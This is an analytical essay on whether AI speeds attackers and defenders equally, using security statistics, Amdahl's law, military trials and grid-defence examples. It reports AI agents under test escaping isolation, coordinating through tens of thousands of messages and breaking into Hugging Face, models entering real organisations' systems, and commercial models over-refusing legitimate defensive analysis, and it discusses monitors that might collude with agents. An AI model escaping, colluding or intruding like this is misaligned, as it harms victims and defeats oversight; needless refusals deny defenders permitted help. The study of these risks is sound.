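In the baseline, v is 4 and everything else is 1. The left side is 1 and the right side is 4, so the attacker goes ahead and succeeds half the time. If the defender doubles both its rates while the attacker stays the same, the left side rises to 4 and the attacker gives up.

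An even speed-up can have the same result. Suppose AI makes the defender's discovery, the defender's repairs and the attacker's search all four times as fast. The left side becomes 4 × 4 = 16, and the right side becomes 4 × 4 ÷ 1 = 16, so the attacker gives up. The race to find the vulnerability is as close as before, but the winner has only a quarter of the time to profit from it.

This works because the attacker is paid by the hour, as a criminal who rents out access to stolen computers might be. If AI also quadruples the attacker's hourly earnings, the right side rises to 64, and the attacker is exactly as keen as before.

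Permanent takeover is different again, since repairs can't take back what the attacker has won. Suppose success brings a single prize worth V. The attacker then stays away only if m ≥ V × r ÷ c, which doesn't depend on repair speed. An even speed-up multiplies both sides by the same factor, so it changes nothing, as the objection claims. If an AI system valued control of the future highly enough, no realistic discovery rate would deter it.

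Majumdar and Chavan also find that a defender may prefer not to pay for full deterrence. In one of their examples, the cheapest plan leaves a one-in-three chance of a successful attack. That plan could make sense for a company whose losses stop when it repairs the system, but it would be a terrible way to prevent extinction.

### An unchanged gap can already be too wide

Even where the objection holds exactly, it shows only that defenders are no worse off in each attack than they were, which is reassuring only if they were safe before. The grid operator that needed 60 hours to stop a 48-hour attack had 0.8 of the time it needed. After a tenfold speed-up on both sides, it needs 6 hours and has 4.8, so the ratio is unchanged and it still loses the grid.

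Improvement may not be enough either. If this operator had cut its response from 60 hours to 50 before the speed-up, its ratio would have risen to 0.96, but it would still have missed the deadline, by two hours instead of twelve.

Sienicki and Sienicki write that a gap that isn't growing is reassuring only if it starts on the safe side of whatever boundary matters and the boundary stays where it is. The boundary could move even if neither side changes how fast it acts. A town might tolerate a day-long grid failure while its hospital has generators and its shops take cash. If the hospital later scraps the generators and the shops stop taking cash, the same failure could kill people within hours.

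## What software attacks and repairs show about the gap

Attackers and defenders in computer security already use AI, and several companies publish how long attacks and repairs take. *Time to exploit* runs from the day a flaw becomes public, or the day its patch comes out, until the first known attack that uses the flaw. It is negative if the attack comes first. *Time to patch* runs until an organisation has installed the repair, but the companies that publish it start counting at different points. Google Cloud (2024) defines *dwell time* as the period between an intruder breaking in and somebody noticing.

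None of these exactly measures harm time or response time. The first attack using a flaw might hit one company out of ten thousand, which leaves the others some time to install the patch. Dwell time ends at detection, but an intruder whom staff notice on day 10 may still be inside on day 20.

### Four years of figures

Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, has published averages for time to exploit since 2018. The average was 63 days for 2018–19, 44 for 2020 and early 2021, and 32 for 2021–22, according to Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*. It was 5 days for 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning attackers typically used a flaw a week before its patch existed.

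For repairs, Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) draws on more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations. Each record follows one flaw on one machine. The flaws all come from a catalogue kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, of flaws that attackers have actually used. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) relies on the same catalogue but measures how long organisations take to repair a flaw completely. The figures, in days, are:

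| Year | Time to exploit (average) | Patch on one machine, from CISA listing (median) | Patch on one machine, from detection (median) | Complete repair (median) | Dwell time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 32 | 13 | 11 | – | 16 |
| 2023 | 5 | 15 | 12 | – | 10 |
| 2024 | −1 | 10 | 9 | 32 | 11 |
| 2025 | −7 | 13 | 9 | 43 | 14 |

The 32-day figure in the first row covers 2021 and 2022 together. Dwell time comes from Mandiant's own investigations, so it describes organisations with a problem serious enough to call Mandiant.

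The companies that produced these figures sell security products or services, and alarming numbers help their sales. Qualys concludes that its readers need automated repair, which it sells. Verizon gathers data from almost a hundred contributors, including Qualys (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*), so the two companies' repair figures are not independent.

The fall in time to exploit is also hard to interpret, because the average mixes flaws that attackers used before a patch existed (zero-days) with flaws they used afterwards. In 2023, 97 of Mandiant's 138 flaws were zero-days. If attackers use seven flaws 14 days before their patches come out and three flaws 30 days after, the average is −0.8 days. If they start using those last three after only 10 days, the average drops to −6.8, and defenders have 20 fewer days to install those patches. But the average would also drop, to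 −7.1, if attackers used the seven zero-days 23 days early and still used the other three 30 days after their patches. Defenders would then have as long as before to install those three patches.

The number of zero-days has not risen steadily. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The dates of first attacks are also uncertain. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that victims often don't publish them, or give only the month or quarter. This uncertainty matters much more for a move from −1 to −7 days than for a fall from 63 days to 5, where it matters little.

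### Did repairs slow down?

Qualys' median of 9 days and Verizon's of 43 probably differ because they measure different things. A company with 200 vulnerable laptops might patch half of them in 9 days and the last one on day 43.

Verizon's figure worsened by 11 days between 2024 and 2025. The share of catalogued flaws that organisations fully repaired also fell, from 38% to 26%. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026) reports that the median organisation had 16 such flaws to deal with, up from 11.

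Qualys maintains that defenders kept up their speed in 2025 but that the volume of work overwhelmed them. Its records did rise by 78% in a year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million, and customers closed more cases than ever. But the median time to close a case, which held steady at 9 days, counts only the cases that somebody eventually closed. The share of all cases still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw rose from 27% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Drawing a straight line between Qualys' figures for day 7 and day 28 suggests that half of all cases were closed by about day 13 in 2024 and day 18 in 2025. By this measure, defenders took longer to make the typical machine safe, whatever the cause.

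By contrast, the average time from detection to repair fell from 32.0 days to 23.6. This average also leaves out cases that are still open, and not enough time has passed for a flaw that CISA listed in November to have taken 300 days to repair.

Repair times vary widely by type of machine. Qualys found that the median for ordinary computers was usually below 14 days, because companies already have software that installs patches on them automatically. For one flaw in Cisco's network equipment, the median was 232 days. Engineers can't restart a network whenever they like, and they still have to install many updates to such equipment by hand. Automation has shortened the response for laptops, but a faster AI would help less with a router whose owner allows maintenance only once a quarter.

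### Where the two times can be divided

Dividing one column of the table by another would not give a speed ratio, because the columns have different starting points. Time to exploit is measured from when a flaw or its patch becomes public, while repair times are measured from CISA's listing or from detection. CISA lists a flaw only after it has evidence of attacks, so some of the harm time has already passed by then. One column is also an average, while the others are medians.

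Qualys has a smaller data set that measures both attack and repair times from disclosure. It covers 52 flaws with a confirmed date of first attack and compares that date with the average time organisations took to repair each one. Repair was slower than attack for 46 of them (88%). Attackers had used 26 of the 52 before disclosure and three more on the day itself, so no response that began at disclosure could have beaten them. Defenders had a head start on the remaining 23 and repaired about six in time.

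One of the 17 they lost was a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic software. Attackers first used it 71 days after disclosure, while repairs took 242 days on average, giving a speed ratio of 0.29. The median repair time of 125 days gives a ratio of 0.57. By either measure, the attack was sudden for a typical organisation if it was among the first targets. A company that attackers reached in month nine had much longer to make the repair, so these ratios are pessimistic for most defenders. Qualys also picked flaws with well-documented attacks, which tend to be the notorious ones.

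The 52 flaws are pooled from four years, so they don't show a trend, and the yearly series show only its direction. Time to exploit fell by more than a month between 2021–22 and 2025, while the median time to repair a flaw on one machine changed by no more than a few days. The ratio has therefore very probably fallen for flaws that attackers use. It is impossible to say by how much, and the ratio becomes meaningless once the average time to exploit drops below zero.

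This looks like evidence that the two sides don't speed up equally, but AI may have had little to do with it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes most breaches to ordinary human and systemic failures, and doesn't count 2025 as the year when breaches became a direct result of AI. Verizon found that attackers do use AI, typically for help with about 15 known techniques. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it saw used techniques that were rare in existing malware. Verizon attributes the rise in attacks on software flaws more to overloaded defenders than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). The figures show that attack and defence were changing at different rates before AI had much effect on either.

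### What faster patching would leave untouched

Qualys also multiplies the number of vulnerable machines by the days each stays vulnerable. Its example is Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool, which affected about 400 machines in the average organisation:

| Period | Machine-days of exposure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before disclosure, when attackers already knew of the flaw | 12,000 | 36% |
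| First 23 days after disclosure | 6,200 | 19% |
| Day 23 onwards | 14,600 | 44% |

If an AI had patched every machine the moment Microsoft disclosed the flaw, more than a third of the exposure would have remained. Defenders could have removed that remainder only by finding the flaw themselves or by limiting what an attacker could do with it. The largest share of the exposure came from machines that people were slow to patch after the first rush of updates, and faster patching could have removed all of that share.

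### Intruders nobody notices

Dwell time has the longest history of the three measures. According to Fixed Intel, the median fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 14 in 2025. Part of the fall may have come from attackers revealing themselves sooner, rather than defenders detecting them faster. Ransomware gangs have to contact their victims to get paid, and in 2025 the attackers themselves informed the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases.

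The recent rise in median dwell time is similarly ambiguous. Mandiant attributes it largely to spies and to North Koreans who got IT jobs under false pretences, two groups with a median dwell time of 122 days. Meanwhile, organisations got better at spotting intruders themselves, finding the first evidence of a break-in 52% of the time, up from 43% the year before. Defenders could have improved against every kind of attacker and still seen the median rise, because a larger share of attackers were the kinds that stay undetected longer.

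Long intrusions are also hard to time. Intrusions that used the BRICKSTORM malware lasted 393 days on average, but many companies delete their logs after 90 days. Those companies' investigators can't tell when such an attack began, so they can't use either a fixed clock or a speed ratio to judge whether it was sudden.

Mandiant's most dramatic figure is the median time between criminals breaking in and passing the access to a second group. It was more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025, at least 1,300 times shorter. The criminals achieved this by cooperating in advance, with the first group installing the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group can then start whenever it likes, so 22 seconds is not the harm time, and the figure doesn't show that attacks became 1,300 times faster. It does mean that a company can no longer count on having eight hours between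 a minor alert and a serious one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and coverage in *Fortune* give these dates:

| Date | Event | Days since July 11 |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
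| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them | 9 |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports | 46 |

Detection, attribution and containment happened at different times and in different companies. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, so it must have detected it on or before that day. Attribution came from OpenAI four days later. Hugging Face could start removing the intruder from its own systems without knowing who it was, but OpenAI couldn't knowingly stop the agents at their source until it connected them with the attack.

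For OpenAI as the defender, the ratio of harm time to response time can be roughly estimated. If the damage could no longer be prevented once the attack ended, the harm time was at most three days and the response time was nine. The ratio was therefore at most about a third, so the attack was sudden for OpenAI even though the agents were running on its behalf. Hugging Face's ratio depends on when it shut the agents out, which these dates don't show.

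*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the companies' early accounts, reports that language models helped Hugging Face analyse its logs and reconstruct what had happened in hours rather than days. The saving is plausible, because the reconstruction covered more than 17,000 events, and a person who spent one minute on each would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks. However, the claim relies on Hugging Face's own account, and there is no controlled comparison with people doing the same job unaided.

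Siddik also found no common measure of how fast attackers and defenders work. "Thousands of actions" is a volume, and "hours instead of days" describes one stage of one response, so the two can't be compared. He concludes that the incident doesn't show that AI favours attack or defence.

Faster log analysis helped people understand an attack that was probably already over. Noticing the agents at OpenAI would have helped more. If a monitor there had raised the alarm within an hour and somebody had switched the agents off within a day, OpenAI might have stopped the attack halfway. According to METR's August report, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. No employee could read that many messages as they arrived, but an AI monitor could, provided it did not collude with the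 agents.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

A case involving OpenAI and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to come to light. The access happened on June 18. OpenAI became aware of it in August, 44 to 74 days later, and the Australian government learned of it on September 10, 84 days after the access. The government therefore found out 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did.

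AI could plausibly have shortened the first of these delays if the access left traces in OpenAI's records. People are bad at searching very large numbers of records for a rare event. Similarly, according to Siddik, Anthropic had to go back through 141,006 test runs to find six in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations.

Some of the second delay may have been spent establishing what had happened, which AI would help with, but somebody also had to decide to tell the government. If a monitor had spotted the access after one day and everything else had taken as long as it did, the government would have heard between June 29 and July 29, after 11 to 41 days instead of 84. Nearly all of that remaining wait would have been between OpenAI finding out and the government finding out. A reporting deadline like New York's 72 hours applies only to that part of the delay.

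The Australian government's response time counts from June 18, no matter how late the news arrived. Its security staff might have been able to close the portal in an hour, but unless they noticed the access themselves, they would not have closed it until September 10.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

If defenders get the strongest cyber models before attackers do, they can find and repair flaws before attackers look for them. The series above end in 2025, so they can't show whether early access shortened repair times in 2026. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon gathered its data before the release of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that disrupted the industry. The annual figures for 2026 will be the first that could show an effect.

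There are already signs that finding software flaws is easier than fixing them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that reports of flaws are multiplying while the capacity to repair them stagnates. The backlog has forced some reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and the Internet Bug Bounty, run by the company HackerOne. Getting better at finding flaws makes the backlog worse unless repair improves too.

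Suppose a software project receives 10 reports of flaws a month and repairs 10. A new model then finds 60 more flaws in one month. If the project still repairs 10 a month, it never clears the extra 60. If AI doubles its repairs to 20 a month, it clears them in six months, so a three-month head start over attackers would let it repair only half of them in time. Some repairs also take far longer than others, as Yun and colleagues found in data on more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software.

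The order of repairs matters as well as their number. When Yun and colleagues replayed that history with an algorithm choosing which repairs to work on, the average number of open flaws fell by more than 90% with the same total effort. This was a simulation, and real maintainers can't move between projects as easily. Most flaws never matter much. Of the 48,172 that researchers disclosed in 2025, Qualys counts 357, or 0.74%, that attackers had used, could exploit remotely and had working code for. Defenders could manage that many if they knew in advance which ones they were. Nobody does, though some organisations guess well. They patched 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaw in 2025, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of cases grew faster, so the share patched early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

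Defenders can also lose access to AI when they need it. When Hugging Face's investigators gave commercial AI models the attackers' commands and code, the models refused to analyse them because an investigator's request looks much like a criminal's. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. Siddik cites an unreviewed study of 2,390 tasks from a student cyber-defence competition, in which models refused defensive requests 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure. One benchmark is weak evidence about refusals in general, but each refusal adds to a defender's response time, and an attacker whose AI has no such restrictions avoids that delay.

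## How much of a faster response is still human judgment

The algebra of an even speed-up assumes that every stage of a response gets faster, including those that people handle themselves. AI might search a power company's logs ten times as fast as its engineers do, but the directors may take as long as before to decide whether to black out a city.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, describes what happens when only part of a process speeds up. If that part takes up a fraction p of the original time and becomes k times as fast, then:

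Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ k]

Take the grid operator that needs 24 hours to stop a 48-hour attack. Suppose that 8 of its 24 hours go on human judgment, such as working out what an odd reading means and deciding what to switch off. Machines do the other 16 hours of work, so p is two-thirds, and the response can never become more than three times as fast. If AI speeds up the whole attack and the machine part of the response by the same factor, the results are:

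| Speed-up of machine work | Harm time | Response time | Speed ratio | Human judgment's share of response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 hours | 24 hours | 2 | 33% |
| 2 times | 24 hours | 16 hours | 1.5 | 50% |
| 4 times | 12 hours | 12 hours | 1 | 67% |
| 10 times | 4.8 hours | 9.6 hours | 0.5 | 83% |
| 100 times | 0.48 hours | 8.16 hours | 0.06 | 98% |

The attack becomes sudden for this operator once the speed-up exceeds fourfold, even though AI has accelerated machine work equally on both sides. At a tenfold speed-up, the operator's machines finish their part in 1.6 hours, but its people still take 8 hours, and nobody can save the grid after 4.8 hours.

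The operator falls behind because this attack has no human stages. Suppose instead that the attackers are a criminal gang who spend a third of the 48 hours making decisions. A tenfold speed-up would then cut the harm time only to 19.2 hours (16 of deciding and 3.2 of machine work), and the ratio would stay at 2. So the objection that both sides speed up equally is sound when human judgment takes up the same share of the attack and the response, but a misaligned AI acting alone doesn't have to wait for human decisions.

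### Share of the time and share of the decisions

A related claim is that a speed race leaves human judgment with the same share of the response as before. Its truth depends on whether "share" means share of the elapsed time or share of the decisions.

The claim is false for elapsed time unless people speed up as much as the machines. In the example, human judgment's share of the time rises from a third to 83%. To keep it at a third, people would have to do 8 hours of thinking in 48 minutes. Finishing in under 3 hours and 12 minutes would be enough to save the grid, but their share would still be about two-thirds. A larger share doesn't give people more control over the outcome, since it mostly means that the machines are idle while people decide.

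The claim can be true if we count decisions. Suppose the response consists of 50 decisions and people make 10 of them. If the machines make the same 40 decisions ten times as fast, people still make 20% of the total. But faster machines tend to make more decisions. If the operator's AI starts checking and isolating individual devices, and makes 990 decisions during the attack, the 10 human decisions are only 1% of the total.

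Figures from AI companies show that the two measures can differ widely. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that sessions with its Claude models spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Yet people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the leading companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. These figures describe everyday research and programming, and the waiting time presumably includes periods when the user is away.

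The distinction between judging and waiting matters in an emergency. If staff spend 5 of the operator's 8 hours trying to reach directors who are asleep or travelling, an on-call rota could remove those hours without reducing the time spent on the decision itself. After the tenfold speed-up, the response would then take 4.6 hours instead of 9.6, and the operator would save the grid with 12 minutes to spare.

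If that isn't enough, the operator will be tempted to hand the thinking over to AI as well. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argue that each further step of automation brings a greater speed-up than the last. In the grid example, handing half of the 8 hours to AI would cut the response from 9.6 hours to 6, making it 1.6 times as fast. Handing over the other half would cut it from 6 hours to 2.4, making it 2.5 times as fast, and only then would the operator save the grid. An operator that has already automated most of its response would therefore have the strongest reason to automate the rest.

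Better AI might also reduce how much thinking people need to do. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as a series of decisions, some of them "novel", meaning that the AI can't predict what the person would want. People have to specify those, check the AI's output and correct its mistakes. In a simulation where 30% of decisions were novel, a more capable AI cut human effort from 0.84 units per decision to 0.36, but a task twice as large still took twice the effort. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, and that an AI able to learn during the task might break it. The idea of novelty is still useful, because a grid operator's staff may have practised many times for a failed transformer but never considered whether to cut power to a hospital to stop an AI.

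### Twice as much code to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to human judgment when one software company sped up. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the main version.

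The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's monthly output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Average output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. Other things at the company also changed over this period, so their main estimate of AI's own effect is smaller, at 1.46 times the earlier output.

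The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The company filled the gap mainly with automated review:

| Pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

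People exercised more judgment in total even though their share of the decisions fell, because there were more pull requests. For every 100 earlier pull requests there were about 310 later ones. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading or no reading at all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how people start to over-trust AI output when there is more than they can review, and how repeated approval requests wear down their attention until they approve by reflex.

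The study found no sign that quality collapsed. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, although this measure misses many kinds of fault. He and colleagues also caution that developers chose when to adopt AI, and that the company was unusually well suited to it. Their figures on review show a trend but not its cause.

The study can't show how well people would review AI's work during an attack. A reviewer at this company could leave a difficult request until morning, and engineers could undo a bad change. As far as the study shows, nobody was deliberately trying to get harmful code past them. The study also measured the share of pull requests that people reviewed, not how much of the elapsed time human judgment took.

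### Battle plans in seconds

The US Air Force has compared people and AI on a task much closer to an emergency. In 2025 it ran three trials under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), using simulated battles.

In DASH 2, seven teams of developers had two weeks to build tools that would help operators choose a weapon for each target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people did alone, with similar accuracy. Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the trials, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the AI took about 8 seconds to produce ten options, while people took about 16 minutes to produce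 three, but some of the AI's options weren't viable. He said a tool might, for example, recommend an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

DASH 3 asked for longer plans that allowed for risk, fuel, timing and routes. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI produced these in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. With the best tools, 97% of plans were viable, compared with 48% of those people made. This compares the best software with typical human performance. The simulation also didn't fully include weather, the kind of detail Claude had worried about, so organisers had to add its effects by hand.

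Producing options is only part of making a decision, and the speedup from AI looks smaller when people also have to choose between the options. In DASH 2, the AI produced options about 120 times as fast (8 seconds against 16 minutes). In DASH 1, average decision time fell sevenfold, according to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain in a follow-on trial in May 2026 whose team completed five or six taskings with AI in roughly the time it had needed for one. The trials used different tasks, and the captain's figure is one person's report, but we would expect this sort of difference from Amdahl's law.

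Checking more options can use up some of the time AI saves. Suppose each option takes a person 90 seconds to check. Without AI, people would spend 16 minutes producing three options and 4.5 minutes checking them, or 20.5 minutes in total. With AI, they would have ten options in 8 seconds and then spend 15 minutes checking them. They would finish only about a quarter sooner, unless they ignored most of the options.

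Most of these accounts come from the organisation that ran the trials and wants to develop the tools. The published results also don't show how long a chosen plan would take to have any effect, or how well the tools would work against an enemy trying to deceive them. Above all, the participants knew that a battle was about to start and what kind of decision they would have to make. In a real emergency, people may spend hours disagreeing about whether an attack is happening, and neither the Air Force trials nor He and colleagues' study measured that delay.

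### Three ways to defend a grid

Institutions can defend themselves with people alone, with people whom AI advises, or with automated systems that follow rules people set beforehand. Suppose the grid operator tries each approach and stops an attack every time:

| Defender | Response time | Harm time of the attack | Speed ratio | Sudden for the people involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 24 hours | 48 hours | 2 | No |
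| People advised by AI | 9.6 hours | 15 hours | 1.56 | No, but it would have been without AI |
| Automated system following people's rules | 1.6 hours | 4.8 hours | 3 | Yes |

If people stop an attack without AI, they had time to stop it, so it wasn't sudden for them. The same is normally true when AI advises them, although the 15-hour attack would have had a ratio of about 0.63 if they had worked without AI.

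The exception is when people approve the AI's advice without being able to judge it. Sienicki and Sienicki write that a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. If the directors approve a shutdown after ten seconds because they have no time to read the evidence, the operator may save the grid, but events have still moved too fast for the directors to judge. In practice, the operator's system is close to automated, even though a person approves the shutdown.

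An automated system can stop the 4.8-hour attack before the engineers finish discussing it. The attack is then sudden for the engineers and directors, who would have needed 9.6 hours even with AI's advice, but not for the operator as an institution, because its defences worked in time. Similarly, a car crash can be too fast for the driver but not for the airbag. Anyone who measures speed against a defender therefore has to say whether the defender includes systems that act without human approval.

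It is harder to say how much of this kind of defence is human judgment. Response time starts when the attack does, so human judgment takes up none of it, even if the directors spent weeks writing the rules. Counting decisions is no easier. If one rule leads the system to disconnect ten thousand devices, that could count as one very important human decision or as ten thousand decisions made without people.

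### Deciding before the attack

White (2026), writing for the US Army War College, expects that where threats move too fast for human judgment, commanders will set the conditions in advance and a machine will act when its confidence in a prediction passes a chosen threshold. Air-defence systems such as Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome already predict the path of an incoming threat and can fire at it automatically.

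The main advantage is that people can think decisions through when they have time. A grid operator's directors could spend a month on a rule, ask outside engineers to criticise it, and try it in drills. They could also limit what the system may do alone. For instance, it might be allowed to suspend a suspicious account for two hours but need a person's approval before blacking out a city. White similarly proposes demanding near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis, accepting less certainty where delay would be fatal, and making restraint the automatic response to uncertainty.

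The disadvantage is that people have to judge a situation before they see it. White warns that AI systems trained on past events can miss unprecedented ones, and that an enemy can feed them false signals. An attacker might be able to cause a blackout without damaging the grid, by forging readings that make the operator's own defences switch it off. A reader who replied to White's article added that a system's confidence score depends on old data and on choices institutions made months or years earlier, so it may be least reliable when circumstances have changed.

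Automatic rules can also trigger each other. In United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, Tshilidzi Marwala imagines an AI that estimates a 70% chance of enemy aggression and adopts a defensive posture. The enemy's AI interprets this as a sign of an imminent attack and responds in kind, which seems to confirm the original prediction. White gives a real example, the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing trading algorithms wiped roughly a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. Each side might have thought carefully about its own rule without considering how the two would interact.

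The Cuban missile crisis shows what people can lose by settling everything beforehand. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced on them within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. During the same crisis, a Soviet submarine captain wrongly believed that war had begun, and the officer Vasily Arkhipov persuaded him not to launch a nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov could not have talked a machine out of launching if it had been following a rule based on the same belief.

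The case for deciding in advance is therefore strongest when the automatic action is easy to reverse and the signal that triggers it is hard to fake. A false alarm that suspends an account for two hours is annoying, but one that blacks out a city could kill people. If only an irreversible action would be fast enough to stop the attack, deciding in advance may still be the best choice, but the people writing the rule have to accept some chance of causing a disaster themselves.

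People also need to remain able to overrule the system. White suggests surprise audits in which staff reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan. These would take time from other work, but an operator whose engineers could no longer understand their own defences would have little basis for revising the rules.

### Making events slower

*When the Red Queen Stumbles* proposes circuit breakers, cooling-off periods and speed limits on algorithms, which would slow events down rather than speed up the people responding to them. It compares how quickly companies and regulators adapt to each other. Companies are about 5 times as fast in tax law, 100 times as fast in financial regulation and more than 1,000 times as fast in high-frequency trading. The paper argues that beyond a ratio of about 100, regulation becomes "administrative theater" that no longer affects what it is supposed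 to govern. Tax and trading differ in many ways besides speed, so the comparison doesn't establish that 100 is a threshold.

The paper rejects having AI judge cases as fast as companies act, on the grounds that this removes the human agency regulation exists to protect. It mainly criticizes JudgeAI, a proposed system deliberately designed to make human influence on decisions impossible. The objection is weaker against an automated defence whose rules people can inspect, suspend and rewrite, though they may not be able to do any of these during a short attack.

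Marwala also wants to add friction deliberately, including by limiting how fast models can retrain without human oversight and requiring human involvement in the most dangerous decisions. He points out that diplomacy and law are slow on purpose, because people need time to weigh consequences and to accept a decision as legitimate.

For the grid operator, friction would lengthen the harm time. Suppose its equipment held every dangerous command for 5 hours before carrying it out, and the 4.8-hour attack depended on such a command. The harm time would become 9.8 hours. The operator's people could then take their full 8 hours and finish in 9.6, with a ratio of about 1.02, without thinking faster or handing a decision to a machine.

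But the delay would also apply to engineers who urgently needed to reroute power during a storm. The operator would have to exempt some commands, and an attacker would look for ways to use the exemptions. Like Luuk's authorization delays, this delay works only on systems the defender controls. A misaligned AI running on its own computers might still have to wait, though, if it needed the operator's equipment to do the damage.

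### Institutions with less time for each decision

Each of these examples concerns a single attack, but institutions may also have to make more decisions in the same number of years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Institutions would then have to deal with new weapons, new forms of political power and questions about the rights of digital minds much faster than they were designed to.

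Forethought accepts that history would have taken the same course if everything, including people, had moved ten times as fast. But people and their institutions are hard to speed up. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Forethought compares this to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

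Progress might be much slower than the forecast of a century in a decade, especially where it depends on lengthy experiments. Institutions can also change some of their habits. A legislature that meets for three months a year could meet for nine, and AI could summarise evidence for its members. Forethought expects AI advisers to help significantly, but still thinks the speed of human brains and the timetables of institutions will slow decisions.

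An increase in the number of decisions affects human judgment's share of them, even if no single decision becomes more urgent. Suppose a ministry can think properly about 10 major questions a year. If 100 arise, it has to ignore most of them, let officials approve AI's answers with little scrutiny, or set general rules and let AI apply them.

Rules set in advance also go out of date faster. After a tenfold acceleration, a regulator that reviews its emergency rules every five years would leave them unchanged through what used to be fifty years of technological change. To keep up, it would have to review them every six months. If each review still took a year, it would have to start the next one when the last was half finished.
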